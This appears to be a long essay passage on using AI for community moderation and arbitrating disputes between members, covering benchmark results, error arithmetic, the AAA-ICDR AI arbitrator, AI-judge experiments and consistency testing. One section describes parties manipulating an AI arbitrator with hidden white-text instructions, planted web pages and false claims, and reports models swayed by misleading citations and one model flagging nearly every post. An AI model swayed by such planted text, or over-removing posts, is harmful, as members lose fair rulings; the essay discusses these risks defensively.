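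| Six large communities | Jev: precedents only | 72.5 | 63.9 | 81.1 |

Adding precedents to the rules raised Jev's score by about five points on the full test set and by twelve in the large communities. The gain was probably smaller on the full set partly because many small subreddits had no precedents. Judging by how Kachwala and colleagues divided their data, about 40% of the test pairs came from subreddits with no other recorded decision.

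Jev's best score on the full test set, 58.3%, is misleading because of the same gap. Jev got this score using only precedents, so it could choose only a rule that appeared in them or "No rules broken". Where there were no precedents, it had to let the comment stand. The score beats GPT-5.2's best of 57.7%, but Jev caught barely a quarter of the violations. In the six large communities, which had plenty of precedents, using precedents alone improved every figure in the table.

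The six communities had between 687 and 1,583 pairs each. With about 80 breaches a month, the example forum would need nine to twenty months to collect as many decisions, provided its moderators recorded which rule each post broke. It might also gain less than those communities, because the test could use decisions made after the comment being judged, while a working system has only earlier ones.

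Precedents did not help every model. Laya gained about one point on the full test set and lost one in the large communities. Precedents can also mislead a model. If moderators have been harder on newcomers, an AI that copies their decisions will be too, and if moderators disagree with each other, it will get contradictory examples. When an amended rule takes effect, moderators should remove precedents based on the old wording, or the AI may keep enforcing the old rule.

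A community with many past decisions could train a small model on them instead. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues did this in *Asking For It*, using decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site that publishes its moderators' actions. Their models receive all of a community's rules and pick the one a comment broke. The models did better than earlier systems for the same task, even in communities absent from the training data, although accuracy fell there. Such a model needs much less computing power than a large language model, and a community that runs its own copy decides when to change it. But somebody has to know how to train and maintain it, and not every group of volunteers has someone who does.

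### How many removals would be mistakes

An error rate that sounds low can make most removals wrong, because most posts follow the rules. Suppose 80 of 2,000 forum posts break the rules, and an AI catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,920. It flags 64 breaches and 96 acceptable posts. If it removes everything it flags, 96 of its 160 removals, or 60%, are mistakes.

In general,

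share of removals that are mistakes = (1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bc]

where b is the share of posts that break the rule, c is the share of breaches the AI catches and f is the share of acceptable posts it wrongly flags. If half the posts broke the rule, as in PluRule, the same AI would be wrong in only about 6% of its removals. A score from a balanced test therefore tells a community little until it puts its own share of breaches into the formula.

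If GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 27.3% of the forum's acceptable posts, as it did with acceptable comments in PluRule, it would make 524 wrongful removals a month. Even if it caught all 80 breaches, 87% of its removals would be mistakes. The true figure would probably be lower, because PluRule's acceptable comments came from the same discussions as the violations and were harder to tell apart from them than ordinary posts would be. But to keep mistakes below 10% of removals while still catching 64 breaches, the AI could wrongly flag no more than seven acceptable posts a month, or less than 0.4% of them.

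A forum could remove posts automatically only when the AI is confident. Jev reports a confidence for each choice, and Mazzoni and Failla checked how often it was right when its confidence was at least 80%. With rules and precedents, 45% of its rulings in the six large communities were this confident, and about 80% of those were correct. Half of the comments broke a rule, so a forum where fewer do couldn't expect as many of its removals to be correct. Confidence is more useful for deciding which posts moderators should look at first.

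Jev was more reliable on the simpler question of whether posts from the social network Bluesky were safe. Of its rulings, 72% passed the same threshold, and 94% of those were correct. Automatic action is easier to defend for content that nearly every community would reject than for posts that may break a local rule about tutorials.

### What a queue changes

The forum can keep the same AI and have it send flagged posts to the moderators. The table compares the options, assuming that moderators correctly judge every post they read and spend one minute on each. Real moderators sometimes disagree, so actual results would be less clear-cut.

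| Arrangement | Breaches removed | Innocent posts removed | Posts each moderator reads a month | Effect while posts wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators read everything | 80 | 0 | 250 | Breaches stay visible |
| AI sends posts to the queue | 64 | 0 | 20 | Breaches stay visible |
| AI filters posts until review | 64 | 0 | 20 | 96 innocent posts are hidden |
| AI removes posts | 64 | 96 | 0 | None |

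Queuing cuts each moderator's reading from over four hours a month to 20 minutes. Letting the AI remove posts by itself would save only those 20 minutes, and members would lose 96 innocent posts, which isn't worth it on a forum of this size.

The choice between queuing and filtering depends on how much harm a post can do before a moderator sees it. If reviews take half a day, a queued advertisement stays visible for that long, which is merely annoying. A link to malicious software could infect someone's computer in that time, so it makes sense to hide suspected links until a moderator has checked them. The 16 breaches the AI missed stay up under any arrangement that relies on its flags, until somebody reports them.

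A queue protects members only if moderators judge the posts in it. The Next Web cites research from the Wharton School in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. If the forum's moderators approved four in five flags without looking, they would remove about 51 breaches and 77 innocent posts. Mistakes would still make up 60% of removals, the same as if the AI had acted alone.

### Should AI only assist moderators?

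In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Anna Neumann and three colleagues argue that a prompt can't guarantee how a model will behave. A model may not follow a moderator's instruction to "Remove all self-promotion", because it also receives instructions from its developer, which take priority over the forum's. Members can also slip their own instructions into posts. Testing the prompt helps, but Neumann and colleagues argue that no technical test can give a community the guarantees it needs.

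They also predict that policy-as-prompt would change the community. Besides losing expertise, moderators may start rewording rules to suit the AI, until the rules express what a model can process instead of what members want. Neumann and colleagues point out that an AI can't take responsibility for its decisions, and conclude that it should only assist people's decisions or supplement their discussions.

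The lack of a guarantee is a weaker objection than it sounds, because human moderators offer no guarantee either, and a community can accept errors that are rare and easy to reverse. The argument from responsibility doesn't by itself rule out automatic removal, since the moderator who sets up a keyword filter answers for its mistakes. But she would have more trouble answering for a language model, because she can't be sure why it made a particular decision.

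These concerns have to be weighed against the volunteers' workload. Researchers cited by Kachwala and colleagues valued Reddit moderators' unpaid work at over $3.4 million in 2020. AI has since made the job harder. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 subreddit moderators about posts written with AI. Most thought these posts harmed their communities, but rules against them were hard to enforce because there was no foolproof way to detect them.

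Overworked moderators may also write harsher rules. On r/opensource, anyone who asks for an exception after trying to post now receives a permanent ban. Help Net Security links this rule to an estimated 20 such messages a day. The moderators told people who don't speak English to "find a different community", because they couldn't tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. One user could no longer share a package they had maintained for nine years without AI, because it had only one contributor. Using an AI to sort requests for the moderators would lead to mistakes, but so does turning everyone away.

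In the example forum, a queue of flagged posts both relieves the moderators and limits the AI to assisting them, because it saves over 90% of the reading and leaves every removal to a person. These two goals conflict in communities with too many posts for the moderators to review every flag. Such a community could recruit more moderators or allow automatic removal for the few kinds of post on which the AI has almost never been wrong.

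A queue doesn't fully address the worry about expertise, because moderators who see only flagged posts lose sight of ordinary ones and never learn what the AI misses. Each moderator could also judge 25 randomly chosen posts a month without seeing the AI's verdict. This would take each of them another 25 minutes, and together the eight moderators would still apply the rule themselves to a tenth of the forum's posts.

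## Arbitrating disputes between members

When a moderator removes an advertisement, she compares one member's post with a rule. A dispute involves two members, and each loses something if the other wins. Suppose Ana complains that Ben copied her guide to repairing an old radio, and Ben replies that they both worked from the manufacturer's manual. The arbitrator has to find out whether Ben copied the guide, which the two texts may not show, and decide what the forum's rule on copying means. The loser will expect reasons, and the outcome has to bind both members or they will resume the argument in another thread.

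Doubt is also harder to handle in a dispute. A moderator who isn't sure whether a post is an advertisement can leave it up with little harm. But if she can't tell whether Ben copied the guide, leaving it up means Ben wins. A community should therefore decide in advance which side wins when the evidence is evenly balanced, and put that rule in the AI's prompt. Otherwise the outcome will depend on the model and may vary each time.

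### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR when including its international division) runs private proceedings in which both sides agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute with a binding decision, called an award. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration body has used to generate awards.

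The service accepts only two-party cases that the arbitrator decides from documents alone, as AAA-ICDR (2025) explained at the launch. Both parties must agree to use it, or the case goes through ordinary arbitration. The association plans to add other industries and higher-value claims first, then disputes with more than two parties.

AAA-ICDR says it trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. A Law360 article (2025) by two law firm partners puts the number of cases at about 1,400. McKinsey's AI division, QuantumBlack, helped build the system, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*.

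AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* describes how a case proceeds:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises what each side submitted, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI writes an overview of the case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. The parties can comment on it for the arbitrator.
4. The AI analyses the main issues. The human arbitrator reviews the analysis and can give the AI feedback.
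5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

Having the parties check the summaries is the step most worth copying. They know their own case best, so they will notice a missing invoice or a wrong date that an outside reviewer would overlook. But they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the AI summarizes their arguments correctly but gives too little weight to a crucial letter, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake.

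Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, doubts that arbitrators will always do their own reasoning. Reviewers tend to accept what a machine recommends, so an arbitrator could gradually come to just approve drafts. The parties can't tell from the signature on an award which parts the arbitrator worked through independently.

A forum could reduce this risk by showing both members the draft ruling and letting each point out factual errors before a moderator decides. The losing member would be tempted to reargue the whole case, so it would be sensible to limit replies to 200 words and to matters of fact.

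Training a model on past awards can also entrench old biases and suppress arguments that the past cases did not contain, according to a commentary in Mealey's International Arbitration Report (2025). Gorer adds that awards are often confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the training cases represent the rest. The invented forum would have too few disputes to train a model on, so it would avoid copying its own past mistakes this way but depend more on whatever a general model had learned elsewhere.

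AAA-ICDR advertises 35–45% lower costs and 20–25% faster decisions. It attributes similar figures to "early results" but gives neither the number of cases nor the method. Law360 listed almost the same figures as expected savings in December 2025, six weeks after the service opened, when few cases can have finished. Gorer repeats them without testing them, and no one appears to have published an independent evaluation. Even if the figures are right, parties with simple cases may be the most likely to choose the AI, which would make it look faster than it is. The figures also don't measure whether the awards are correct.

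The format would suit a forum quite well, because most of the evidence in a dispute between members is already written and dated. Consent is harder to replicate. An executive of the association told Mayer Brown's webinar that "no one can force you to do it", which is true of two companies that can fall back on an ordinary arbitrator. If a member's only alternative is to wait two months for an overworked moderator, her agreement to use the AI means much less. Gorer similarly worries that, in arbitration itself, high-value disputes could keep getting a person's full attention while small ones go to the AI.

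### Juries of token holders and panels of models

Some blockchain projects have designed arbitration for groups with no association or court behind them. Kleros, which runs on Ethereum, uses juries of people who hold its token. Anyone who wants to serve locks up some tokens, and a program draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who have locked up more. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those who vote with the majority earn a fee and share the tokens that the minority forfeits. The loser can pay for an appeal to a larger jury.

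The payments give jurors a reason to read the evidence, but they reward agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose a juror believes Ana is right but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the other jurors will side with Ben. If jurors gain ten tokens for voting with the majority and lose ten for voting against it, a vote for Ben earns this juror four tokens on average and a vote for Ana costs four. Kleros relies on the truth being the easiest answer for jurors to converge on. That is plausible when the question is whether a parcel arrived, but less so when the correct case takes an hour to understand.

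In at least one documented case, a Mexican dispute between a landlord and a tenant, the arbitrator put the question to Kleros jurors and included their answer in the award, which an ordinary court enforced in 2021. As with the AI arbitrator, a person remained responsible for the award.

GenLayer, a newer blockchain, is designed to have language models decide disputes. Each dispute goes to a small group of computers called validators, each running a model chosen by its operator. One validator proposes an answer and the others vote on it. Anyone who objects can pay to have a larger group consider the case. The program's author chooses whether the other validators do the task themselves and compare results, or only check the proposed answer against some criteria. The second method is a weak test for a close dispute, because well-argued rulings for Ana and for Ben might both pass.

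A panel corrects errors only to the extent that its members make different ones. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge. On cases where each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent judges is right only about 32% of the time. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. An appeal to a larger panel of similar models therefore costs more and makes the ruling look more authoritative, but is not much more likely to find the mistake.

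Models do differ on some questions, but then whoever chooses the models can decide the case. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model has become an exercise of legal judgment. Suppose one model always rules for Ana on the evidence about the radio guides, and another always rules for Ben. A five-member panel made up of copies of these two models will rule for Ana if it has three copies of the first, and for Ben if it has three copies of the second. Where operators choose their own models, the most popular model has the most votes.

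Kleros could have the same problem without adopting AI itself. Jurors who want to vote with the majority could ask a popular chatbot, assuming that other jurors will do the same, and the jury would then give one model's answer.

### Experiments with AI as a judge

Courts provide the best evidence on how a model decides between two sides, because researchers have given models the same cases as real judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to behave more like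 the judges, but none worked.

Their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 with an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. Participants had to decide which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. As *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, some had to apply Wyoming's rule, under which the law of the state where the accident happened governs. Others applied South Dakota's looser standard, under which the law of the state with the most significant connection to the case governs. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which side seemed more sympathetic.

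Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges did about as well as a coin toss, and the two newest models made no mistakes. But under South Dakota's standard, Klerman and Spamann took the correct answer to be the state where both parties lived. A standard is meant to leave judges some discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been defensible decisions. Errors under Wyoming's rule are much harder to defend this way.

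Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. The second experiment supports this less well than the first, since the judges did not favour the sympathetic side. They may have had another idea of fairness or misread an unfamiliar area of law. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says the judges did make some factual and legal errors.

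*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found a similar consistency in criminal sentencing. Every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The study treats this as a sign of accuracy, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. Averaging cancels out one judge's bad mood but not a prejudice that most of the judges share, so a model could match the average perfectly and still reproduce that prejudice.

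### Should the rule bend?

The Washington Post, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, noted that the results could show either judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom". Which reading is right matters even more on a forum than in court, because the moderators know the people involved.

Strictness protects members with few friends. If Ana, who joined last month, accuses Ben of copying her work, and Ben has answered beginners' questions for ten years, a moderator may find it hard to believe her. An AI that disregards Ben's popularity gives her a better chance. She also knows what to expect, because the AI will apply the rule as written.

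Suppose the forum's rules say that a member who doesn't answer a complaint within seven days loses, and Ben misses the deadline because he is in hospital. The rule exists to stop people from ignoring complaints, which he hasn't done. Almost any moderator would give him another week, but a strict arbitrator would rule against him because the text contains no exception. The members could add an exception for illness, but it wouldn't cover other emergencies, such as a flooded house. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

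*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found that it is hard to get a model to apply rules while also using common sense. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference, although precedents had helped Jev to enforce subreddit rules. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

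All of these models now have successors, and a newer one may balance the two better. In the meantime, a forum can make some use of the rigidity by asking the AI for two rulings, one that applies the rule as written and one that does what seems fair to both members. If the rulings agree, applying the rule strictly is probably harmless. If they differ, as they should in the hospital case, a moderator knows she has to decide whether to make an exception. When she makes one, she should publish it with her reasons, so that the next member in hospital gets the same treatment.

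### Terms the community left open

Ana and Ben's dispute falls under a rule that members must not "pass off another member's work" as their own. Some of the members who voted for it may have taken "work" to mean sentences, and others photographs or the order of the steps in a guide. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for what can happen when a model is given a term like this. The model picks one of several legitimate meanings and presents the result as the answer, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the question.

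Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main legal example is an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". A US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT, which said it could. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. Critics usually worry about that inconsistency, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think a perfectly consistent answer would also be a problem, because it would assume that "landscaping" has one correct meaning for the model to find. A judge would normally set out the competing meanings, choose one and defend the choice in public.

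Defining the term more precisely helps only partly. The forum could state that "work" includes the order of steps, but moderators would still have to decide how many steps in the same order are too many. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, from vagueness, where its meaning is clear but its boundary isn't. A careful definition can remove ambiguity and still leave vagueness.

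An arbitrator has to settle the question because Ana and Ben need an answer. Human arbitrators also pick one meaning, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to. The harm depends on whether anyone can see and contest the choice, and on how far it spreads. If the moderators add the ruling to the AI's precedents, one hasty reading of "work" could affect every later complaint about copying. Some judges limit this spread by deciding only the case before them and avoiding general statements, and a forum's arbitrator can do the same.

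Members may also have agreed on a rule because it was vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that diplomats write open clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same treaty. Members who share their photographs freely and members who guard them may both have voted for the forum's rule. An AI that confidently defined the rule would be deciding against one of those groups on a question the members never voted on.

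The remedy is to have the AI bring out the disagreement. Gur-Arieh et al. cite a system, described by Dave Wilner, that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it back to the people who write the policy. In an arbitration, the moderators can ask the AI for the two or three most reasonable readings of the disputed word and the outcome under each. He et al. reduced disagreement among models by telling them how to interpret rules. Gur-Arieh et al. object that this treats disagreement as noise, when it can be a sign that reasonable people would disagree too. For the same reason, unanimity among a panel of models is weak evidence that a word has only one meaning.

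Many communities' rules use words such as "reasonable", and researchers have begun to compare how models and people apply them. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on one comparison, in which chatbots did well in some areas but showed "worrisome trends". Even a model that matched the general public perfectly might misjudge a particular forum's standards. Radio restorers, for example, may consider it reasonable to spend forty hours on one dial and rude to suggest buying a new radio.

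### Parties who write for the machine

People adapt their arguments to whoever is judging them, and with an AI arbitrator they can also test those arguments in advance. AAA-ICDR sells a Resolution Simulator, powered by its AI Arbitrator, that models how an arbitrator might decide a case before anyone files it. The result could persuade a company to drop a hopeless claim, but a company could also try ten versions of its argument and file the one that does best. A forum member could run similar tests for free by putting the published rule and prompt into the model the forum's arbitrator uses.

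A party can also use cruder methods, such as hiding instructions to the AI in text that people can't see, like white letters on a white page, or writing at great length in the hope that the model will give more weight to the side that wrote more. If the AI arbitrator searches the web, a party can publish a page for it to find.

Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, shows how much one freely accessible page can influence AI models' answers to a disputed legal question. French lawyers disagree about whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council would review a budget that the government adopted by ordinance. Most of the debate took place in paywalled journals, but one eminent jurist argued for the Council of State in a free blog post. When Charlotin asked AI models, some answered "the Council of State" and relied mainly on that post. Others noted that the debate was open but still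 relied heavily on the post. In most of his attempts, the models also cited a blog post that reached the opposite conclusion, but rarely used it for more than background.

These were informal trials, and Charlotin doesn't accuse the jurist of writing for machines. He says an honest contribution can look the same as an attempt to shape the models' answer in advance. He suggests considering whether the writer has a stake in a pending case, whether the page appeared before others had joined the debate, and whether the writer has an official status that models tend to trust. On a forum, the equivalent would be Ben editing a wiki page called "What counts as copying" the week before Ana complains.

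The simplest defence is to limit the AI to the rules and a file of documents, with no access to the web or the wiki, and require it to cite an item in the file for each finding of fact. This stops either side from influencing the AI with material planted elsewhere, but it also excludes useful evidence that neither side thought to submit. If evidence appears to be missing, the AI can request it, and both members should see the request and the answer.

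Each side also needs to see everything the other has filed, exactly as the AI receives it. If a program converts every document to plain text and shows the result to both members, any text hidden in white letters becomes visible, and the other side has good reason to point it out. Sharing the file won't by itself expose a misleading argument, so each member also needs a right to reply. For example, Ben may be the only person on the forum who knows that a page Ana quotes comes from a different edition of the manual.

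None of this removes the advantage of writing well, or of having a better AI write for you. A strict word limit helps a little. The arbitrating AI can also reduce each statement to a plain list of claims, ask the member who wrote it to approve the list, and decide from the approved lists. That protects members who argue clumsily or in a second language, though it may lose the nuance of a point that depended on careful wording.

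### Ana and Ben's dispute

Ana posted her radio guide in March and Ben posted his in June. She says 14 of his 20 steps match hers and wants his guide removed. A moderator who isn't close to either of them asks whether they will let an AI prepare the case. If either refuses, she will prepare it herself just as quickly. Both agree, and the moderator tells them that if the evidence is evenly balanced, Ben's guide will stay unchanged.

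The file contains the rule, the two guides with their dates, and up to 500 words from each member. Ana lists the matching steps. Ben adds the relevant pages of the manufacturer's manual and says he has never read Ana's guide. The AI sees nothing else. Each member reads the other's filing and may reply once. Ana points out in her reply that step 12 of her guide gives the wrong value for a capacitor. Ben's guide gives the same wrong value, but the manual gives the right one.

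The AI's first summary of the case lists 14 matching steps. Ben points out that 11 of them also appear in the manual in the same order, and Ana checks and accepts this. That leaves three steps in dispute, one of which contains the shared mistake. If the members had not checked the summary, the moderator might have started from a figure that made Ben look much guiltier than the evidence did.

The moderator then asks the AI to list the main readings of "work" and the result under each, with references to the file. If "work" means wording, Ben has not broken the rule, because he wrote every sentence from scratch. If it also covers what a member found out by experiment, three steps may break it. The AI adds that the shared mistake suggests Ben used Ana's guide but doesn't prove it, since both could have taken the value from a third source.

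The moderator asks Ben where he got the value, and Ana sees the question. Ben says he can't remember. The moderator concludes that he probably used Ana's guide. She also decides that the three steps are Ana's work, because Ana had tested them on her own radio and the manual doesn't mention them. Removing Ben's whole guide would be excessive, since 17 of its 20 steps take nothing from Ana that isn't also in the manual. The draft ruling therefore requires Ben to credit Ana for the three steps and correct the capacitor value.

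Both members get the draft and have 200 words to point out factual errors. Ben reports none, but Ana notices that the ruling credits her with step 9 instead of step 10. The moderator corrects this and publishes the ruling under her own name, with a note on what the AI did. She limits the ruling to steps that a member worked out by testing, leaves open whether the order of steps can ever count as someone's work, and adds that question to the list for the members' next vote on the rules.

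## Testing whether like cases get like answers

If two other members bring the forum a dispute like Ana and Ben's next month, they should get the same ruling. An AI could rule differently for four reasons: the random draw behind each token came out differently, someone worded the question or ordered the material differently, the new case differs in a detail that the rule ignores, or the provider changed the model. Nobody can tell from one odd ruling which of these was responsible, but moderators can test for each separately.

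The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of test cases whose ruling changes when only an irrelevant feature changes. To calculate it, the moderators need a fixed set of test cases, say 100 old posts, and a record of every ruling.

| Source of variation | What the moderators change | What they keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing: they run each case five times | Everything |
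| Wording and order | The phrasing of the question, or the order of the options or statements | Case, rule and model |
| Irrelevant details | A detail of the case that the rule ignores | Question, rule and model |
| Model version | The model | Cases, rule and question |

### Running the tests

The repetition test comes first because moderators need to know how many verdicts change by chance before they interpret the other tests, just as they do before interpreting a replay of past cases. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of AI models that grade text, calls a model's agreement with itself "self-reliability". Models that reason before answering can lack it too. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked commercial reasoning models which side should win a legal case, and the same model sometimes answered an identical prompt differently.

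For the wording test, the moderators word the same question in several ways, such as "Does this post break the rule?" and "Is this post allowed?" Because "yes" to the first means the same as "no" to the second, they translate each answer into "remove" or "keep" before comparing. In a dispute, they also move Ben's statement ahead of Ana's. If the AI then rules for Ben, the order may have decided the case.

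Members have to agree on which details are irrelevant before they can test whether those details change the AI's answers. For example, whether a member sounds upset shouldn't affect a ruling on her link to a free tutorial. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested the effect of tone on legal questions by rewriting expert descriptions in calm everyday language and then in distressed language. The rewording barely affected some of the three leading models tested but significantly affected others, so a forum has to test the model it uses.

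A member may also add a false claim, such as "Moderators here have always allowed this." *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) added misleading citations to legal cases and found that larger reasoning models were swayed more easily than some smaller, simpler ones. On one measure of resistance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 43%, while the smaller Llama 3.1 scored 78%. The suggested explanation is that models trained to reason at length become better at justifying whatever they are given.

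The version test runs the same cases through the old model and the new one. Both the number and the direction of the changes matter. If the new model turns ten "keep" verdicts into "remove" and only two the other way, it has probably become stricter, because chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time. No one appears to have measured how often a community's rulings change from one version of a model to the next. The closest evidence is the test on DAO proposals, where GPT-5 flagged nearly everything under a prompt that had worked tolerably well with GPT-4o.

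### How many cases to test

Suppose 12 of the 100 cases flip across five wordings. The true flip rate for posts like these could easily be higher or lower than 12%. A standard formula for the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. Here it gives about 7% to 20%. With 48 flips in 400 cases, it gives 9% to 16%. A moderator who edits the prompt and sees the flips fall from 12 to 9 out of 100 therefore has little reason to celebrate.

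The result also depends on which cases the moderators choose. Suppose half of the 100 test cases are borderline and half are ordinary, and the AI's ruling flips on 11 of the borderline posts and one of the ordinary ones. If 100 of the forum's 2,000 monthly posts are borderline, the AI's rulings would be unstable on about 22 of those and 38 of the other 1,900. That is 60 posts, or 3% of the monthly total, compared with 12% of the test cases.

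But one flip in 50 is a poor basis for an estimate. The interval for ordinary posts runs from about 0.4% to 10%, or between 7 and 200 unstable rulings a month. Ordinary posts are easy to collect, so the forum should test several hundred of them.

### The insurance experiments

Judges have begun asking language models what words mean, as Judge Newsom did with "landscaping". He hoped models trained on so much everyday English could predict how ordinary people use a word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this with 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident breaks a navigation device in the car. The model has to decide whether the owner is covered, based on how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". A moderator does something similar when she applies a short rule to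 a post that nobody foresaw.

The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways. The plainest asked whether John was covered by the insurance, "yes or no". Others reversed this to "no or yes", asked whether he was not covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two options in either order. The researchers put the questions to GPT-4 and 14 models that anyone can download. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, which largely removed random sampling as a cause of variation.

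The model gave the same answer to all nine questions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 scenarios. GPT-4 accounted for five of those nine combinations. Asking Llama 70B whether it agreed that the person was "not covered", instead of "covered", shifted the share of scenarios it judged covered by 44 percentage points. The shift was 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions.

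These figures overstate the problem for a forum, because no moderator would ask "Do you disagree that this post does not break the rule?" People find such questions confusing too. The four most troublesome wordings produced 67% of the answers that differed from a model's majority answer. But even without them, the models were consistent only 33% of the time. The published counts also imply that changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" reversed between 4% and 22% of the answers. GPT-4 was more consistent than the overall figures suggest, since in another 63 scenarios only one of the nine questions changed its answer.

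Purushothama and colleagues then compared the models with 1,338 native English speakers in the US (1,346 by another count in the paper), who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study, with about 30 people judging each scenario. GPT-4 came closest to their judgments. On the plain yes-or-no question, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered". The only other model above 50% was the instruction-trained Llama 70B.

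GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of scenarios when the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one of GPT-4's worst misses, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and she claims under a policy that covers a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people did.

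### Newer models and the case for trusting them

All 15 models are now old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the smallest, GPT-2, from 2019. Purushothama and colleagues also chose models with little training beyond text and following instructions, because the judges had based their hopes on the amount of text used to train models. Their results are therefore more useful for designing a test than for predicting how a current model would perform.

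Petersen and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5 in 2026. With reasoning switched on, the model was fairly robust to rewording, but its answers still did not match people's well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) also reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. Rewording is probably a smaller problem for a forum using a good model today than the insurance experiments suggest.

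Models that reason do not always give better answers. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (Gubelmann and Hongler, 2026) reports that models got less than 70% of 196,000 evaluations of constitutional reasoning right, and that some mid-sized models without reasoning beat downloadable models with it.

The best-known argument for relying on models comes from the law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who proposed using them to interpret contracts. They argue that the method only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfect. That standard is reasonable, since a judge can also look for a dictionary that supports the reading she prefers. Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of their five contract scenarios and found that the answers depended considerably on the wording. Some of the paraphrases changed the text quite a lot, so a few of the changed answers may have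 been justified. Hoffman and Arbel do not appear to have published a reply to these experiments.

Eric Martínez defends the models. He found that GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of questions taken from real court cases, and concluded that models can track public opinion at least as well as courts do. That figure is close to the 83% in the insurance experiments. The two sides mostly agree that the models are wrong about a fifth of the time, but disagree on whether that is acceptable. That error rate seems too high for deciding court cases. On a forum, it might be acceptable for choosing which posts a moderator should read first, but not for suspending members.

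Kruse (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate the 2,835 participants in a survey on the meaning of "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated answers and the real ones. Simulating a survey is more promising than asking for a single verdict, because it can show that people are divided. But the survey was published in 2020, so the model may have learned its results in training, a concern Kruse addresses. A match on one well-studied word also doesn't show that the method would work for "self-promotion" on a forum of radio restorers.

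*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that fluent text is not enough to make an interpretation legitimate, and that supporters have yet to explain what else is needed. In a community, members' consent to the method could be part of what is needed, but they can consent sensibly only if they know how often the method's answers change.

### How often moderators disagree

An AI's flip rate means little without a human figure to compare it with. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content on 24 subreddits over five years. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions on it. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of all decisions.

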